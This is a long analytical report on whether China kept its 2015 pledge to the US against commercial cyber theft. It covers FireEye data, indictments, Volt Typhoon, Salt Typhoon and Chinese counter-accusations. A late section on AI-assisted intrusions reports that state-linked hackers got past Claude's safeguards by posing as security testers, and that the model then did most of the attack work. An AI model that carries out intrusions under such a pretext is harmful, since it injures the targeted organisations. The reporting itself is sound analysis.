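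American intelligence chiefs were cautious too. Soon after the pledge, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, questioned how far the Chinese government orchestrated all the hacking, according to Juneau Empire's *US intel official not optimistic about cyber deal with China*. The Washington Times (2016) quotes his prepared testimony from February 2016 that private experts had found "limited ongoing cyber activity from China" but had not verified that the state sponsored it or that anyone used the stolen data for commercial gain. Clapper had seen "some reduction" but thought it was still unclear whether China was strictly complying.

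He was describing what private experts had verified, and his own agencies may have known more. The administration had just made the deal, so it also had little reason to announce that the deal had failed. In April 2016 Admiral Michael Rogers, who led the National Security Agency (NSA), told senators that the Chinese were still hacking American companies. Rogers considered it an open question whether the hackers then passed what they found to Chinese industry.

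The most detailed evidence from this period is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, an American security company that had tracked Chinese hackers for years. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it found 262 break-ins, 182 of them into American organisations' networks.

FireEye dated the start of the decline to "mid-2014", more than a year before Xi arrived in Washington. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the number of intrusions at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

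FireEye's study found that 13 of the groups repeatedly broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The study still led to some headlines that were more favourable to China. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China "appears to be abiding" by its pledge.

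FireEye lists ten examples. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. Another group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to copy them out. Two of the ten cases involved American military projects, which the pledge did not protect from spying. FireEye does not report seeing business secrets leave a network after the pledge in any of the ten cases. The study is good evidence that Chinese groups kept hacking companies, but it does not establish that they broke the agreement.

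### What a security firm's count misses

A security firm can count only the intrusions it detects, mostly on its own customers' networks. FireEye used its investigations, its monitoring service and data from its products, and acknowledged that its view of each region depended on which customers it had there. If hackers became better at hiding, FireEye's count would fall even if the hackers stole as much as before. FireEye describes one group that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014. Some of the new tools had features to avoid detection.

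FireEye's count also includes only successful break-ins, so better defences would reduce it even if Chinese hackers tried just as often. This is one reason CrowdStrike could report continuing attempts while FireEye reported a steep fall. FireEye's monthly figures appear to include every break-in under way that month, so one that lasted several months would be counted in each of them. Removing intruders sooner would then lower the monthly totals even if the hackers' intentions hadn't changed.

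The totals also don't measure damage. If a hacker breaks into a company that manages the computers of 50 others, it counts as one break-in, even if all 50 lose secrets. Comparing the 72 groups with the 13 is misleading too, because FireEye reviewed 72 groups of all kinds over more than three years, while the 13 were only those that repeatedly hacked companies in certain rich countries over nine months. Other Chinese groups were active in Russia and around the Pacific.

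FireEye's head of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was difficult to know whether intruders worked for a state and whether they wanted economic or military secrets. The 72 groups probably included soldiers, contractors, patriotic amateurs and criminals. FireEye also often saw thefts of data that could serve both an army and a company, such as navigation technology. Only someone who knows what happened to the data afterwards can tell whether the theft served a military or commercial purpose.

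Still, the fall was probably real to some extent. FireEye made money from responding to attacks, so a decline in Chinese hacking hurt its business. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016) reports that the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. American intelligence leaders also told the Senate in January 2017 that China was still hacking the United States, but at a reduced rate, according to SC Media's *Intel officials*. A year later, Clapper's successor, Dan Coats, still put the volume significantly below its level before September 2015.

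### Why detected hacking fell

The cause of the fall in detected hacking matters for any later agreement. If the pledge caused it, Beijing can restrain its agencies when it has promised to. If China's internal reforms caused it, Beijing may have given up nothing by making the pledge. If the hacking moved to more skilled hackers, the Americans may have mistaken better concealment for restraint.

*2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis by an American naval officer, makes the best case for the pledge. It compares attack data and Chinese policy from before and after September 2015. Chua concluded that the agreement was probably not a turning point but did speed up a decline in attacks that was already under way, and that the data suggested a genuine Chinese effort to comply. However, the figures can't show why attacks fell, and they have all the gaps of a security firm's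 count.

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, so the September 2015 pledge cannot have started it. American pressure could have, since prosecutors charged the five Chinese military officers in May 2014, around the time the decline began. FireEye lists those charges among the likely causes, along with the later threat of sanctions and public reports that exposed Chinese hackers. The pressure that produced the agreement may therefore have contributed more to the decline than the agreement itself.

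The second explanation is Chinese domestic politics. *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quotes Segal's account of the American case. He wrote that many hackers had been using state equipment after working hours to steal for private profit, and that Xi's anti-corruption campaign caught them. The military then reorganised, creating the Strategic Support Force in December 2015, and in effect told its hackers to concentrate on military goals.

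The dates only partly fit this account. Xi was already promising to punish corrupt officials in January 2013, well over a year before the decline began, and the new force was created when the decline was well advanced. The campaign may have taken time to reach the military's hackers. If Segal is right about the moonlighting, some of the earlier theft was never government policy, so it would have been easier for Xi to give up.

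The third explanation is that commercial hacking moved from the military to units connected with the MSS. ASPI reports that the ministry's hackers are significantly more skilled, so they would have appeared less often in FireEye's data. Later American indictments support this explanation, since they mostly concern people whom prosecutors or outside researchers connected with the MSS. But in the same indictments, prosecutors date the ministry's hacking of companies to 2010 or earlier. The ministry is therefore more likely to have continued its own hacking while the military withdrew than to have taken over work it had not done before.

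These explanations are compatible, and the most plausible account combines them. American pressure and Chinese reforms probably reduced the military's conspicuous hacking, while the ministry continued more discreetly. The effect of the pledge itself is the hardest to isolate. The best sign that it had some effect is that the volume of hacking stayed low for more than two years after Xi's visit, even though the immediate danger of sanctions had passed.

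### The American accusations of 2017 and 2018

On 27 November 2017, American prosecutors published charges against three men connected with Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. They alleged that the men had hacked Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, an American maker of positioning equipment, over several years. The Trimble theft is the most relevant to whether China broke the 2015 agreement. Trimble was developing satellite navigation technology to help phones and tablets find their location more accurately. According to the indictment, between December 2015 and March 2016 the hackers took at least 275 megabytes of Trimble's data, including trade secrets that could have saved a competitor millions of dollars in research.

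This is a detailed allegation of commercial theft within months of the pledge, but the prosecutors did not allege that the Chinese state had directed it. They may have left this out for diplomatic or legal reasons, since the security company Recorded Future had linked Boyusec to the MSS that May. Still, the indictment alone does not establish a breach.

In written testimony in February 2018, Rogers told senators that hackers based in China had apparently kept stealing secrets from American businesses, universities and defence companies after the pledge, and he cited the Boyusec charges. This was a firmer judgement than in 2016, when he had said the "jury is still out". But "hackers based in China" still left open who employed them, and Xi had not promised to stop the theft of defence secrets.

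The US Trade Representative, who handles American trade disputes, was blunter in a report of 22 March 2018, which found that China "continues its policy and practice" of hacking American firms for commercial information. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*, Paul Triolo of Eurasia Group said this amounted to a ruling that China had violated the agreement. Segal said it looked like the first official statement that the agreement was not holding. Earlier complaints had been that China was exploiting the agreement's grey areas, such as the hacking of defence contractors.

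CyberScoop also noted that the trade office gave no specifics about the incidents after 2015. The report's most striking claim concerned CNOOC, a state-owned oil company. According to Asia Times, the trade office supported the American charge that Chinese hacking served national industrial policy by citing evidence that state firms could request stolen intelligence through a classified system. If this is true, it is the link between spies and companies that Rogers had been asking about. But the evidence comes from unpublished intelligence, and the public account does not place the CNOOC case after September 2015. The office was also building a legal case for tariffs, so it had a reason to make the evidence look as strong as possible.

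The October 2018 charges in a case about jet engines identify the alleged participants most clearly. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, prosecutors name two officers of the MSS's Jiangsu branch. They allege that the officers' hackers, helped by two employees of a French manufacturer in China, tried to steal the design of an engine for commercial airliners. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop a comparable engine at the time. The alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge, so the case is good evidence of how the ministry worked but not that it broke the pledge.

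On 8 November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA adviser, said at a conference that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. He said Chinese hacking had dropped sharply after the pledge, but that behaviour had worsened over the previous year. His statement deserves some weight because an official who only wanted to attack China had no need to credit the agreement with an effect, but he gave no cases that outsiders could check.

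Later that month, the Trade Representative published an update, which found that China had not changed its conduct and that its hacking of companies had reportedly become more frequent and sophisticated. The office relied partly on security firms such as CrowdStrike, which had ranked China the most prolific state hacker of the first half of 2018. That ranking does not show that China's hacking had returned to its level of early 2014, or that it was meant to help Chinese companies.

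The strongest accusation of 2018 came on 20 December, when US prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, alleged members of a hacking group known as APT10. Prosecutors said the two had worked with the Tianjin branch of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The group had allegedly broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries, in fields including banking, biotechnology and mining. Prosecutors dated the hacking from 2006 to 2018, which would put part of it after the 2015 pledge. The US government said the hacking violated that pledge, and several allies publicly supported the accusation.

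### How the cases fit the wording

The table compares the main cases with the pledge's three requirements. It also includes a later case: in July 2021, American prosecutors charged three officers of the MSS's Hainan branch and a hacker who allegedly worked for them.

| Case | Dates | State direction | Theft of business secrets | Intent to help companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's seven companies | From 26 September 2015 | Inferred from the hackers' methods | None, because CrowdStrike blocked the attempts | Inferred from the victims |
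| Trimble | December 2015 to March 2016 | Prosecutors did not allege it | Alleged in detail | Plausible, but no known recipient |
| Jet engine | January 2010 to May 2015 | Alleged, with named MSS officers | Alleged | Strongly suggested by a state-owned company's similar project |
| APT10 | 2006 to 2018 | Alleged, through the Tianjin branch | Alleged | Inferred from the victims' industries |
| Hainan | 2011 to 2018 | Alleged, with named MSS officers | Alleged | Alleged, including help for state-owned companies seeking contracts |

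In the Trimble case, prosecutors described a specific commercial secret but did not identify a state employer. They did identify one in the APT10 case, but no Chinese company that received a particular secret. APT10's hacking probably had a commercial purpose, because its targets included so many mining, packaging and medical equipment companies that it is hard to see what military use an intelligence service would have for them all. But access to a firm that manages other companies' computers is also useful for political spying, and the group allegedly stole personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy.

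The Hainan indictment comes closest to alleging every element of a breach of the pledge. Prosecutors said much of the stolen information would bring Chinese companies significant economic benefit by sparing them long and costly research. They also said the hackers sought information to help state-owned companies win contracts abroad, such as for high-speed railways. These are explicit claims about purpose, but some of the conduct predates the pledge, and some victims had military or political value.

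These are allegations, and the accused were in China, out of reach of American courts. Belgium did extradite one MSS officer, Xu Yanjun, also of the Jiangsu branch, in 2018, and in 2021 an American jury convicted him of trying to steal jet engine secrets in a scheme that continued after the pledge. But Xu worked mainly by cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation, not by hacking, so his conviction is better evidence that China broke the weaker statement of 2015, that states should not misappropriate intellectual property by any method, than that it broke the promise about hacking. The conviction does make it harder to believe that the ministry had lost interest in foreign companies' secrets.

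### Parallel pledges to other countries

In September 2018 ASPI and its American and German partners concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking its commitments in the United States, Germany and Australia. If they were right, American politics alone cannot explain the American complaint. But the evidence for Germany and Australia in ASPI's summary is much weaker than the verdict suggests.

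For Germany, ASPI cites a 2017 industry survey in which 53 per cent of companies reported espionage, at a cost of €55 billion a year. The survey was about espionage in general, and the German Interior Ministry named Russia and Iran as well as China among the main culprits. For Australia, the largest loss ASPI mentions is the £800 million that a Chinese attack reportedly cost the mining company Rio Tinto. The attack became public in 2012, five years before China's pledge to Australia. For the period after the pledge, ASPI cites an attack on the Australian National University, which may not have been intended to help companies, and reports in which Australian intelligence did not name China.

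The APT10 accusation later that year better supported the idea that China had broken similar commitments to other countries. Britain said the group's hacking violated both China's 2015 commitment to Britain and the G20 pledge. Britain and Australia share intelligence closely with the United States, so they were not fully independent witnesses. But they risked losing trade with China, and had often preferred not to accuse Beijing by name.

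### China's denials and its demand for proof

China has never accepted any of this. After the APT10 charges, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts and said that China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. The denial is so broad that it is hard to believe. It covers the years before the pledge, for which the evidence of theft is strong, and it rules out even a rogue unit or a corrupt officer, although ASPI's account of Xi's anti-corruption campaign suggests there were many.

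Beijing's demand for evidence is more reasonable. When the United States and its allies again accused China of hacking in July 2021, the Foreign Ministry replied that the technical details they had published did not form a complete chain of evidence. This is often a fair description of the public record. FireEye itself writes that investigators never find a "smoking gun" and must build a case from many small clues, such as working hours and language settings, some of which a hacker could fake.

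But Beijing controls much of the missing evidence. In the 2015 agreement, each government promised to respond to the other's requests for information about malicious hacking. The Justice Department has said that it asked China for help with Boyusec under that arrangement before announcing the charges, and received no meaningful response. If so, China may have broken its promise to cooperate, even if nobody can prove that it ordered the theft. A failure to respond would also be much easier to check than a hacker's intent, since each government has a record of what it sent and received, though neither has published the correspondence.

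Even a complete technical record could show only which computers the intruders used and perhaps who operated them, not why their superiors wanted the files. The best proof of motive would be an order, an informer or an intercepted message, which American agencies would be reluctant to reveal.

### The American position since 2018

Later administrations continued to accuse China of stealing business secrets by hacking. In May 2024, after reviewing the tariffs that followed the 2018 report, the Trade Representative concluded that China had persisted and in some respects become more aggressive, including through cyber theft. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies put the stolen intellectual property at hundreds of gigabytes, taken from companies on three continents. These complaints concern theft in general and do not check individual cases against the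 terms of the pledge. The amount stolen is little evidence of who ordered the thefts or which companies gained.

That same month, American prosecutors charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two police officers and employees of a contractor called i-Soon, with hacking for money. The MSS and the police allegedly paid for some break-ins in advance, while in other cases the contractors hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards, which makes it harder to judge how far the state directed the hacking. Paying for a theft in advance is plainly "knowing support", but it is less clear whether buying the results afterwards also counts. Many of the alleged victims were dissidents, religious groups and foreign governments, so the pledge did not cover much of this hacking anyway.

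By 2026, some American complaints were about Chinese companies copying American AI models by distillation. Even if distillation counts as theft, proving that China broke its 2015 pledge to Obama would require evidence that the government was involved as well as the companies. The pledge is also hard to apply to Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, the hacking groups that dominated American warnings by then, because their main alleged targets were infrastructure and communications rather than trade secrets.

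### How certain the breach is

It is well established that hackers in China kept breaking into foreign companies after the September 2015 pledge. Several governments reported it, as did American security firms with different customers and methods. It is almost as certain that detected break-ins had already fallen steeply by the time of the pledge.

A Chinese state agency probably directed or knowingly supported at least one theft of business secrets after the pledge, and probably did so at least partly to help Chinese companies. The main reasons to think so are the APT10 and Hainan charges. The Ministry of State Security's earlier pursuit of a jet engine makes those charges more believable because it shows that the ministry already worked this way. The agency's purpose is less certain than its involvement, because nobody has publicly traced a secret stolen by hacking after September 2015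 from the ministry to a Chinese company that used it.

The United States has not published the intelligence behind several stronger claims, including the claim that state-owned companies routinely order stolen secrets from Chinese spies and Joyce's judgement that China was well beyond the agreement's bounds by 2018. It is also not publicly known whether Xi approved the later thefts, ignored them or failed to prevent them. American officials who say that China broke its promise therefore have fairly good evidence, but those who say that Xi never meant to keep it are guessing.

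## Hacking the 2015 agreement did not cover: infrastructure, telephone networks and each side's accusations

By 2026 the two governments' sharpest disputes over hacking were about conduct that neither had promised to give up. Their main pledge in 2015 was about stealing business secrets, so it does not cover hiding in a water company's network in case of war or collecting a politician's call records.

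In testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) recalled American hopes in 2015 that China would limit its hacking to targets Americans considered legitimate. Lohn left open whether that would have ruled out hacking infrastructure. The agreement's published text is narrower than the hopes Lohn described. Only its weaker promises might cover infrastructure hacking, such as the promise to answer requests for information about "malicious cyber activities". Americans who cite infrastructure hacking as another broken promise are therefore mostly wrong about what China promised, even if they are right to be alarmed.

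### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who, according to American officials, work for the Chinese state. The officials accuse the group of pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a later conflict.

According to Bamber and Shelley's *Major Cyber Incident* (2026), the break-ins began in mid-2021 and took place on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. When Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, it had only medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

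American agencies were firmer nine months later, when they confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations in a notice published by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024). They said their evidence strongly suggested that China was preparing destructive attacks that would endanger civilians and hinder the American military in a major crisis.

The agencies inferred this purpose largely from the choice of victims, because targets such as water companies hold few state secrets. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that the hackers spent 300 days inside part of the American electricity grid in 2023. The victim was a small-town utility in Massachusetts, an unlikely source of intelligence.

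Most recently, in October 2026, Lumen, an American telecommunications company that monitors internet traffic, reported that Volt Typhoon had been using another hidden network for about three years. According to unnamed sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the hacking operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. Lumen first noticed the network in late 2023, just as the FBI was dismantling an earlier one, so the takedown evidently did not stop the group for long.

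*Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Lumen has warned hundreds of victims. The hackers concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, which Lumen took as a sign that they wanted to be able to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. But most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, whose files any foreign intelligence service would want to read. American officials acknowledge in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) that such targets are useful both for gathering intelligence and for causing damage.

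Lumen's findings are therefore good evidence that the hackers are persistent and well funded, but weaker evidence of what they intend. The lead researcher also cautioned that the findings did not capture all of the group's activity. Nobody has publicly linked Volt Typhoon to a blackout or a loss of water supply.

China says American intelligence agencies invented the story. In April 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company 360 published a report that called Volt Typhoon a "swindling campaign" aimed at Congress and American taxpayers, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China* (2024). They blamed criminals for the hacking. American agencies might exaggerate to get bigger budgets, but that does not explain why Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined in the accusation, although these allies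 rely heavily on American intelligence.

### The Geneva meeting

Some of the evidence about Volt Typhoon comes from a conversation between American and Chinese officials at a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, led the American delegation, according to SOFX's *China Hints at Role in US Cyberattacks During Secret Meeting* (2025).

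The following April, the Wall Street Journal reported that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's Foreign Ministry, had indicated at the meeting that the infrastructure attacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, wrote, citing the Journal's story, that Wang was responding to a suggestion that pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure could count as an act of war.

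None of the Chinese officials directly said that China was responsible for the attacks, according to the Journal passage quoted in Paganini (2025), *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, though many headlines said that China had "admitted" them. The Americans in the room, and others who heard about the meeting later, took Wang's words as confirmation and as a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan. The Americans' surprise is some evidence for reading his words as confirmation. They were used to hearing Chinese officials blame a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

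Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the story "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025). He did not say what Wang had told the Americans instead, and neither government has published a record of the meeting.

Lin's answer suggests how the Americans could have misunderstood Wang. Lin rejected the accusations about Volt Typhoon and then immediately said that any American attempt to use Taiwan to contain China would fail. If Wang moved from one subject to the other in the same way, the Americans may have heard a causal link that he did not intend. Alternatively, Wang may have meant what they heard, and Beijing may have wanted to be able to deny it. The Journal's story is probably accurate about what the American officials believed, but it cannot establish what Wang meant.

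### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that spies through telephone companies. The group has been active since at least 2019, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025).

American officials say that Salt Typhoon targeted nine American telecommunications companies in 2024, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and stole call recordings and a large number of call records, according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The FBI estimated that the hackers stole more than a million call records. Fortune (2025) reported that they also targeted the calls and text messages of more than 100 Americans, including Trump.

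Call records show who talks to whom, even without the content of the calls. The hackers also took some of the directives that American law enforcement had given to telephone companies. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said in an interview published in the Daily Herald that the directives helped them work out whom the United States suspected of spying. A Chinese intelligence service could use this information to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

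In August 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in several countries described a wider campaign that overlapped with Salt Typhoon and also targeted transport, hotels and military networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) said the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

The FBI notified at least 600 organisations that Salt Typhoon had shown interest in their systems, and said the group had targeted some 80 countries, Defense One (2025) reported. The notifications do not necessarily mean that the group broke into those systems.

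American officials have been inconsistent about how objectionable Salt Typhoon is. In TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns*, Leatherman calls the targeting broad, indiscriminate and "well outside the norms of cyberspace operations". According to SecurityWeek, however, Washington regards Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation, while Salt Typhoon resembles American spying on its own adversaries. Trump told Fox News in June 2025 that the United States does such things to China too.

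Leatherman objected to the scale. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 weaken that objection, because they showed that the agency itself collected telephone records in bulk.

### The shelved sanctions

In January 2025, three days before Joe Biden left office, the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company that it said was directly involved in the Salt Typhoon break-ins. It also said the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had strong ties to the company, but it did not sanction the ministry.

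The Financial Times reported on 3 December 2025 that the Trump administration had halted plans to punish Chinese hackers. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) explains that officials feared derailing the truce of 30 October, in which China had suspended its controls on rare earths. The administration had also decided against major new export controls, according to the same report.

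The Financial Times cited several unnamed officials, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and the White House did not immediately comment. Without denying the story, an American official told Axios (*How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*, 2025) that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security".

The administration had not penalized the ministry it held responsible for Salt Typhoon. Axios also wrote that the administration had not responded publicly at all, but American agencies and their allies had named three Chinese companies in their August warning. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their actions against China during economic talks, and that Washington could still charge individual hackers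 or hack back.

On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department announced the seizure of internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) reports that, according to the department, both platforms were run by a Chinese contractor whose clients included the MSS and the military.

On 8 October the department seized seven more domains, which it tied to Integrity Technology Group, a company in Beijing. Investigators found that the hackers had scanned the networks of an American power company and two foreign airports for weaknesses, but the court papers do not establish that they got in (Zhang, 2026, *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure*).

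These seizures came shortly before and after the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, so the trade truce did not stop every American response to hacking. But seizing a web address harms Beijing much less than sanctions on its main intelligence agency would. If the Financial Times was right, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that China's control of rare earths protects it from the more serious penalties.

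### China's accusations against the United States

China says the United States hacks it in the same ways, and its best evidence comes from American documents. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to spy on Huawei's customers in other countries through its equipment.

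According to Der Spiegel, the NSA also obtained the source code of some Huawei products. Source code is a business secret, so this case shows that the 2015 pledge's test of intent protects the United States as well as China. The White House said it did not give such intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. Some of the documents were public, and American officials did not disown them.

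Chinese investigators have made most of the later accusations themselves. In September 2022 the Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. They described 41 hacking tools and said that 16 of them exactly matched NSA tools leaked years earlier by a group called the Shadow Brokers. They also said that 98 per cent of the attacks took place during American office hours.

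This is the same kind of evidence that American security companies use against China, and it has the same weaknesses. Anyone could also have copied the leaked tools. Outsiders could compare the Chinese description with the leaked files, but they could not examine the university's computers. The accusation is still plausible, because a university that does military research is an obvious target for the NSA. The alleged hacking would not breach the 2015 pledge.

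China named individuals in its accusation about the **Asian Winter Games**, held in Harbin in February 2025, but gave less information that others could check. *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* (Chen, Master and Lee) reported that Harbin police put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list that April and said the University of California and Virginia Tech were also involved. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Lin said the attacks had gravely harmed the security of critical infrastructure in the surrounding province.

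Chinese investigators counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems. Such totals normally include a lot of automated probing, and this one does little to show whether the three people on the list were involved. The police did not publish evidence that would let outsiders link them to the attacks.

China's closest counterpart to the Volt Typhoon accusation concerns the **National Time Service Center**, which keeps the country's standard time. Banks, power grids and telephone networks need accurate time. In October 2025 the MSS said the NSA had stolen data from employees' phones starting in 2022, then used 42 tools against the centre's internal network in 2023 and 2024. The MSS said it had solid evidence, and Chinese specialists published a description of the tools. As with the university, only China has access to the centre's computers.

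*China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lin said this case exposed an American practice of pre-positioning for destructive attacks, and that Washington had never responded to it. He was replying to the American seizures announced the day before, which he said were not based on evidence.

Some Chinese claims are too general to assess. In August 2025 a Chinese industry association reported over 600 attacks on important Chinese institutions in a year. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that this figure covers state-level hackers from all foreign countries. The association attributed only two specific cases to the United States.

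Feng also quotes an unnamed Chinese expert on a group called NightEagle, which allegedly steals from Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The expert said the group began targeting organisations that use large AI models after China's AI industry took off. The Chinese security company Qi An Xin had described NightEagle in 2025 and placed it in North America, largely because of its working hours. This accusation comes closer than any other Chinese one to what the 2015 pledge covered, but the expert described the aim as stealing intelligence and did not say that any American company had received the secrets.

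American accusations are generally easier to check than Chinese ones. American security companies compete with one another and sometimes contradict their government, and prosecutors have to put at least some of their case before a judge. Chinese security companies such as 360 work closely with the authorities and have little freedom to disagree with them in public.

That makes the details of the Chinese accusations less certain, but it is not evidence that the NSA is innocent. The agency's job is to spy on foreign governments and militaries, so it has very likely targeted China's defence research. It rarely confirms or denies particular operations.

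### Whether pre-positioning breaches the UN norm

In July 2015, two months before the pledge, a UN group of experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed on voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its international obligations, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its service to the public. Obama and Xi welcomed the group's report in the same documents that contained their pledge.

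On a plain reading, hidden access to infrastructure such as a water system does not breach this norm until somebody uses it to damage the infrastructure or impair its service. The access may make future damage much easier, but the experts did not mention preparation.

Pre-positioning arguably does harm already, because a utility may have to shut down equipment to remove the intruders. The intruders do not intend that harm, since they are trying to remain unnoticed.

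A better argument relies on the UN Charter, which forbids threats of force as well as force itself. A secret break-in is hard to describe as a threat because the victim does not know about it. But if Wang's reported remarks meant that China had hacked American infrastructure as a warning over Taiwan, then China used its hidden access to intimidate the United States. Lawyers would still disagree about whether disrupting a port or a power grid amounts to force, and Beijing denies both the hacking and the warning.

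Neither government has an obvious interest in making the rule stricter. In an October 2012 directive that Snowden leaked, Obama told officials to identify foreign targets for possible cyber operations. Attacking such targets at short notice usually requires already having access to them. A ban on pre-positioning would therefore restrict American military planning as well as Volt Typhoon, and China's complaint about the Time Service Center suggests that Beijing knows this.

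Each side could also break such a ban with little fear of being caught. Hackers often need the same access for spying as for sabotage, so an inspector who found them in a network might not be able to tell which they had planned.

### AI-assisted intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers disguised their requests as legitimate security testing. They succeeded in only a small number of cases. According to Axios, the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

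Lohn did not think the attacks were sophisticated. The hackers used familiar tools, but AI let them try many approaches. Organisations usually rely on several imperfect layers of defence, and an attacker that keeps probing is more likely to get through all of them.

The public evidence that China was behind the attacks is thin. Anthropic did not explain in detail how it linked the hackers to the Chinese state, and security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces they could use to check the claim. Chinese officials denied involvement and said that China opposes hacking. Anthropic had evidence that no outsider had, because it could see how the hackers used their accounts, but Beijing is unlikely to trust the account of an American company that supports chip controls.

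The attacks might have breached the 2015 pledge, because some targets were companies with valuable secrets. But Anthropic did not show that the hackers wanted those secrets for Chinese businesses.

Anthropic's later case, in which two of the hackers turned out to be undergraduates in Hunan, shows why attribution may become harder. A skilled and well-organised attack used to suggest a government was responsible. As AI does more of the work, students can attack targets that once required a professional team, and victims can infer less from an attacker's skill.

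AI companies' records can help when hackers use a model that runs on the companies' own computers, but hackers who download an open model and run it themselves leave no such records.

Specialists in both countries see the problem growing. The Chinese company 360 told Feng that state-level attacks on China were becoming more automated and harder for human defenders to handle alone. Chen Yixin's September 2026 complaint about American models was based on the same concern. Officials on both sides fear much the same technology, but each side describes the other as likely to use it.

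### The main accusations compared

| Accuser | Alleged act | Public evidence | Reply | Pledge it would breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and allies | Volt Typhoon hid in American infrastructure from 2021 | Technical reports by agencies, Microsoft and Lumen, but no published intelligence on who gave the orders | China blames criminals and says American agencies invented the state's role | Not the main 2015 pledge, and the UN norm only if damage follows |
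| United States and allies | Salt Typhoon spied through telephone companies from 2019 | A joint warning that names three companies, and FBI figures that outsiders cannot check | China denies it | None |
| United States | Hackers used a Chinese contractor's platforms to break into American agencies (announced August 2026) | Domains seized with a court's approval | China says there is no evidence | None, if the aim was political espionage |
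| Anthropic | Chinese state hackers used Claude against about thirty organisations in 2025 | The company's own account, without technical traces | China denies it | The main 2015 pledge, if the aim was to help Chinese companies |
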